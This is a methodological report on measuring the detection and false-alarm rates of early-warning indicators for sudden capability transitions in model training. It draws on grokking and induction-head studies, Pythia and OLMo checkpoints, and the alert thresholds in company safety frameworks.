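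In Clements and Ozgul's experiment, an alarm fired when a combined index rose a set number of standard deviations above its running mean. With a threshold of one standard deviation, warnings came up to 16 days before the tipping point, but the alarm also fired falsely in over 50% of the control populations. With two standard deviations, false alarms fell to about 10%, the best combinations detected up to 65% of collapses, and warnings came up to 11 days ahead. They preferred the stricter threshold.

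Whether a manager should loosen the threshold depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. Loosening it adds at least 40 percentage points to the false-alarm rate and at most 35 to the detection rate. If one population in 20 collapses, and leaving aside the value of the extra days of warning, loosening can be worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 22 times as much harm as a false alarm. The 10% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it represents one of only ten control populations, and its upper limit is 39%.

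Clements and Ozgul ranked their combinations by detection rate minus false-alarm rate. At a base rate of one in 20, this amounts to assuming that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. They also caution that a threshold of two standard deviations doesn't correspond to a fixed false-alarm rate. Even a stable system will cross it eventually, so longer records need a higher threshold. A report therefore has to give the length of the control runs alongside the false-alarm rate.

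### A table to fill in

Studies that can't fill in every row should enter "not measured" for the missing values, because a zero or a blank could be mistaken for a good result. *Richness Is Not Evenness (2026)* followed models through successive generations of training on their own output. One alarm rule fired in all 75 sequences, with a median lead of one generation. But every sequence eventually degraded, and the study states that it therefore cannot estimate a false-alarm rate.

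| Item | What to report | Example: main test by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The criterion, and any horizon or minimum lead | First step with 99% test accuracy, with no minimum lead |
| Runs | Positive runs, each kind of control and its length, and exclusions with reasons | 5 positive, 12 controls trained to step 6,000, probably 4 excluded for generalising early |
| Alarm rule | Threshold, persistence, and how and when the tester fixed them | 10 times baseline in two windows in a row, chosen as a rule of thumb |
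| Detection | Count, rate and 95% interval, by run | 4 of 5 (80%, interval 28% to 99.5%) |
| False alarms | Count, rate and 95% interval, by run and by kind of control | 6 of 12 (50%, interval 21% to 79%) |
| Lead time | Median and range at the same threshold, plus misses and late alarms | 1,068 steps (142 to 2,426), with one late alarm |
| Precision | The value in the test and at a realistic base rate | 40% in the test, about 8% at one in 20 |
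| AUC | The value, its interval and how each run got its score | 0.93 (0.75 to 1.00), from a ranking of whole runs |
| Simple rivals | The same figures for a fixed alarm, a plain measure such as the loss, and the training settings | Weight decay alone would probably score 5 of 5, with 0 of 12 false alarms |
| Search | Number of indicators and rules tried | At least 3 alarm rules and 4 measures of the network's activity |
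| Cost | How much worse than a false alarm a miss must be for the alarm to change a decision | About 12 to 48 times, at a base rate of one in 20 |
| Repeat test | The same rule on other runs | 0 of 5 detected, 0 of 11 false alarms |

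## Whether a measured false-alarm rate carries over to a new training recipe

Wang and colleagues tested an alarm rule that raised false alarms in half of the controls in one group of seeds and in none of the controls in another, although both groups came from the same range of training settings. A laboratory that adopts an indicator will usually change more than the seeds, since its next model may differ in size, data, batch size or learning rate from the runs that set the threshold.

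### Grokking runs with a changed recipe

Howe examined this problem with the 466 grokking runs, in which small networks learned either to do modular arithmetic or to recognise handwritten digits. On the digit task, the forecasters used a content probe, which measures how far the network has formed the internal structure that the task needs, and the weight norm (the overall size of the weights). The norm adds context because, in ordinary runs, networks never generalise at some norms.

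One forecaster combined several measures and raised false alarms on at most 5% of controls. On held-out seeds, it gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalisation. When Howe fitted the forecasters to runs with the ordinary recipe and tested them on runs with an intervention, the combined forecaster no longer gave advance warning. A rule based on the weight norm alone also failed, with a median lead of zero. The content probe alone still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it is prone to false alarms when controls form much of the same structure without generalising.

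Howe describes a trade-off between robustness and false alarms. It arises because internal structure alone doesn't show whether a network is about to generalise or has stalled. A forecaster therefore needs context to avoid false alarms on stalled runs, but the context it learns is specific to the training recipe.

Suppose a content probe crosses its threshold in all 20 positive runs and in 8 of 20 controls. Those eight controls have a norm above 60, while every positive run is below 55. Adding the condition "norm below 57" removes all eight false alarms and still detects every positive run. If a new recipe holds the norm at 70 and the network generalises anyway, the combined rule will never raise an alarm. A developer who rechecked only the false-alarm rate would see that it was still zero and miss that the detection rate had fallen from 100% to zero.

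Something similar happened in the arithmetic runs. Howe's study of representational priors found a weight norm of about 50 in ordinary runs and 105 to 150 in runs with an added objective that grouped examples by shared answer. Ordinary training held at those high norms never generalised, so a forecaster fitted to runs without the added objective would predict that no run with a norm above 100 generalises, but most runs with the objective did.

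Fitting the forecaster to more varied recipes helps only if they produce the kinds of training states that the new recipe will. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the weight norm at chosen values and found that high norms delayed grokking. By Howe's account of the result, the time to grokking is proportional to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by its critical value, so a norm 10% above that value roughly doubles the time. But no setting of weight decay produced these slow, high-norm states, so a forecaster fitted to runs with many different weight decays would have had no examples of them.

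As a remedy, Howe kept the content probe and replaced the fitted context with a fixed condition. The alarm could fire only while the weight norm was in a range where generalisation was possible, and Howe took the limits of this range from companion papers rather than fitting them. On the changed recipes, this rule gave 12,400 steps of warning, or 53% of the delay, and missed no transitions.

This is promising, but the paper gives no separate count of false alarms for the rule. The 466 runs also came from work for the companion papers, so the limits may partly reflect the data used to test them. The remedy requires knowing how the norm affects grokking, which researchers learned by intervening on the norm directly. Thresholds fitted on arithmetic did not transfer to digits, and those fitted on digits did not transfer to arithmetic.

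### Timing forecasts at new configurations

For induction, Howe tested the frozen previous-token rule on new training recipes. The rule forecast that the transition would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. A third test used a different forecast, described below. The table gives one-sided 95% limits calculated from the counts.

| What changed | Forecasts correct | Lower limit on true coverage | False alarms | Upper limit on false-alarm rate |
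|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network and less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 74% | 0 of 3 | 63% |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 61% | 0 of 3 | 63% |
| New learning rate, with the proportional rule | 5 of 5 | 55% | 0 of 2 | 78% |

(The paper does not state the number of controls in the third test, but its totals imply two.)

These tests measured timing much better than false alarms. Even with all eight controls pooled, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 31%, and none of the eight was a trap control. The trap language, unlike a new language of the same type, gave the network a new use for previous-token heads, and the rule fired in every blocked run on it. The size of a recipe change therefore matters less than whether the change introduces something else that can raise the indicator.

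The forecast that the transition would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm was wrong when Howe changed the learning rate or batch size. Halving the learning rate multiplied that gap by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. The usual gap of 975 steps would therefore grow to between 2,200 and 2,300, and the forecast interval would end more than 1,000 steps before the transition.

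A fixed horizon has the same weakness. With a horizon of 1,500 steps, nearly every alarm in the original runs was correct. At half the learning rate, most alarms would count as false, even though the indicator still rises before the transition.

Howe then found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the transition. The median fraction was 0.843 over 80 runs, and half of the runs were between 0.825 and 0.865. For the trap language, Howe used the stricter rule that also requires a behavioural signal. The new forecast placed the transition at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For example, an alarm at step 5,500 gives an interval from about step 6,100 to step 7,500.

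This interval is more than four times as wide as the old one and contains all 80 earlier runs. If the new learning rate had made no difference to the fraction, there would have been about an 89% chance of all five fresh runs falling inside the interval. Passing 5 of 5 is therefore only modest evidence, and it is compatible with a true coverage as low as 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The ratios themselves are stronger evidence than the count, because all five were between 1.16 and 1.23, close to the earlier median of 1.19.

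Howe has no tested explanation for the fraction and notes that it may depend on the architecture or the ability. If the fraction does hold, a recipe that reaches the transition in half as many steps also gives half as many steps of warning.

### Pythia and OLMo

Published checkpoints let researchers try an indicator on models that someone else trained. In the five Pythia suites that Howe examined, the previous-token alarm went off one to eight checkpoints before copying ability appeared. In four of the five, it also went off before an alarm based on a training-loss threshold chosen in hindsight.

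Howe then applied the same thresholds to two generations of OLMo, a family of models from AllenAI. At 8 billion tokens, OLMo-1 had a previous-token score of 0.43 but a copying advantage of 0.71 nats, below the 2-nat criterion, which it met at 12 billion. OLMo-2 had a score of 0.22 and no copying ability at 1 billion tokens, and met the criterion at 21 billion. In all three families, therefore, the previous-token score rose before copying ability did.

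The size of the lead is much less certain. OLMo-1's lead depends on the criterion, because with a cutoff of 0.5 nats the checkpoint at 8 billion tokens would already have counted as having the ability. Aoyama and colleagues had avoided OLMo because its first checkpoint comes at 4 billion tokens, and they thought induction heads had probably formed by then. Howe's result doesn't rule out such early formation, since the heads may have existed at 8 billion tokens but still been weak.

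All seven suites acquired the ability, so they provide no false-alarm rate. Howe also argues that public suites can't test forecasts for individual seeds because they have only one run per recipe. That is true of the original Pythia models, but *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

The remaining obstacle to measuring how transition timing varies between seeds is the spacing of Pythia's checkpoints. Copying ability appears between consecutive checkpoints at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and step 1,000 (2.1 billion). A spread as narrow as the one among Howe's 30 small networks would fit easily in this gap, so all the Pythia seeds could appear to transition at the same time.

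The extra seeds are more useful for measuring false alarms because they include the natural controls that Baherwani and colleagues found among the smaller models. Van der Wal and colleagues also report loss spikes in two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters. An indicator that reacts to instability might raise an alarm during such a spike, and a test on small, stable networks would not reveal this.

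### A single large run

A developer of a very large model usually trains one run per recipe, with no blocked counterpart. One run isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate, because it gives only a single result, alarm or no alarm. Even five large runs with no transition and no alarm would leave an upper confidence limit of 45% on the false-alarm rate.

A false-alarm rate measured on small networks may well not apply to large models. A large model trained on varied text uses each internal component for far more purposes than a two-layer network trained on an artificial language does. Large runs also differ from small ones in many settings at once, and any of these differences could make a threshold fitted on small runs unreliable.

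Howe acknowledges an even earlier obstacle, that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Baherwani and colleagues traced several other abilities in Pythia, including working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and found that the relevant attention patterns appeared at the same checkpoint as the ability. But they looked for patterns that had changed since the previous checkpoint, so their method would not have picked out an earlier signal.

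Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most practical step a large laboratory could take. The compute required depends on how far the runs can be scaled down. Showing a false-alarm rate below 5% takes 59 clean controls, which would use 59% of the main run's compute if each used 1%, and about 6% if each used 0.1%.

Some evidence supports extrapolating from small models for induction. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the timing of induction heads, and it held from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. But a formula for when an ability appears doesn't show that an alarm will stay quiet when the ability is absent. A model small enough to be cheap to train may also never gain a more advanced ability, even with nothing blocking it, which would leave no positive runs to compare with the controls. Blocking is also harder for a broad skill such as hacking. Induction depends on repeated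 text, but it is much less clear which training data hacking depends on.

Howe recommends repeating the calibration after any recipe change that could alter the pace of training. A developer can't always predict the direction of the effect. Longer contexts, for example, made induction heads form earlier in natural text but later in the artificial task studied by Muşat and colleagues. The pace can also change within a run. Howe varied the learning rate between runs, but many language models, including Pythia, lower it as training proceeds, so the fraction of 0.843 may not hold for them.

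Recalibration also has to include positive runs. In the invented example with the norm condition, testing the rule only on new controls would have confirmed a false-alarm rate of zero, even though the rule no longer detected anything.

In a single large training run, a model will acquire some narrow skills and not others. If a developer applies one general alarm rule to 200 skills and the model never acquires 80 of them, those 80 can serve as controls. This requires no extra training, but the 80 results share one model and one recipe. If the correlation between any two of them is only 0.1, they provide about as much information as nine independent controls. No alarms in nine controls gives an upper limit of 28% on the false-alarm rate. The estimate also applies only to skills like those 80, and the dangerous ability may not be similar to them.

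All three methods give stronger grounds for rejecting an indicator than for approving one. If an alarm fires in small blocked runs, as the previous-token alarm did in the trap language, a developer has a concrete reason to distrust it in a large run. Its false-alarm rate in the large run is still unknown if it doesn't fire in the small ones.

### Alert thresholds in company safety frameworks

The companies that train the largest models look for warnings mostly in what a model can do, and less in quantities logged inside it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes "early warning evaluations", which assess how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability. It also defines alert thresholds, which should flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. An alert threshold is an alarm rule with a time horizon, so it could have a false-alarm rate,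 but the framework's account of these thresholds doesn't give one.

The framework also lets the company move a threshold after an alert, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the dangerous level. This may be sensible when a threshold was too cautious. But unless the company also records the original alert as a false alarm, nobody can later work out how reliable the alerts were. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework more broadly for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

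Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a risk threshold. This leaves room for judgement as the science develops, but no one can measure a false-alarm rate without a fixed rule.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automated research is a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met on November 10, 2026, because of what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The declaration is in effect an alarm raised before the event, and one alarm can't establish an error rate, whether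 it proves right or wrong.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 both discuss false positives in their executive summaries. These false positives are legitimate requests stopped by the classifiers that block misuse. Neither these summaries nor the two frameworks' accounts of their thresholds give a false-alarm rate for any capability indicator.

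Companies could begin to measure a false-alarm rate without training any extra models. For each alert, they would publish the threshold in force at the time and whether the model reached the dangerous level before the next assessment. They would also need to publish the assessments that raised no alert, because calculating the rate requires counting those too.
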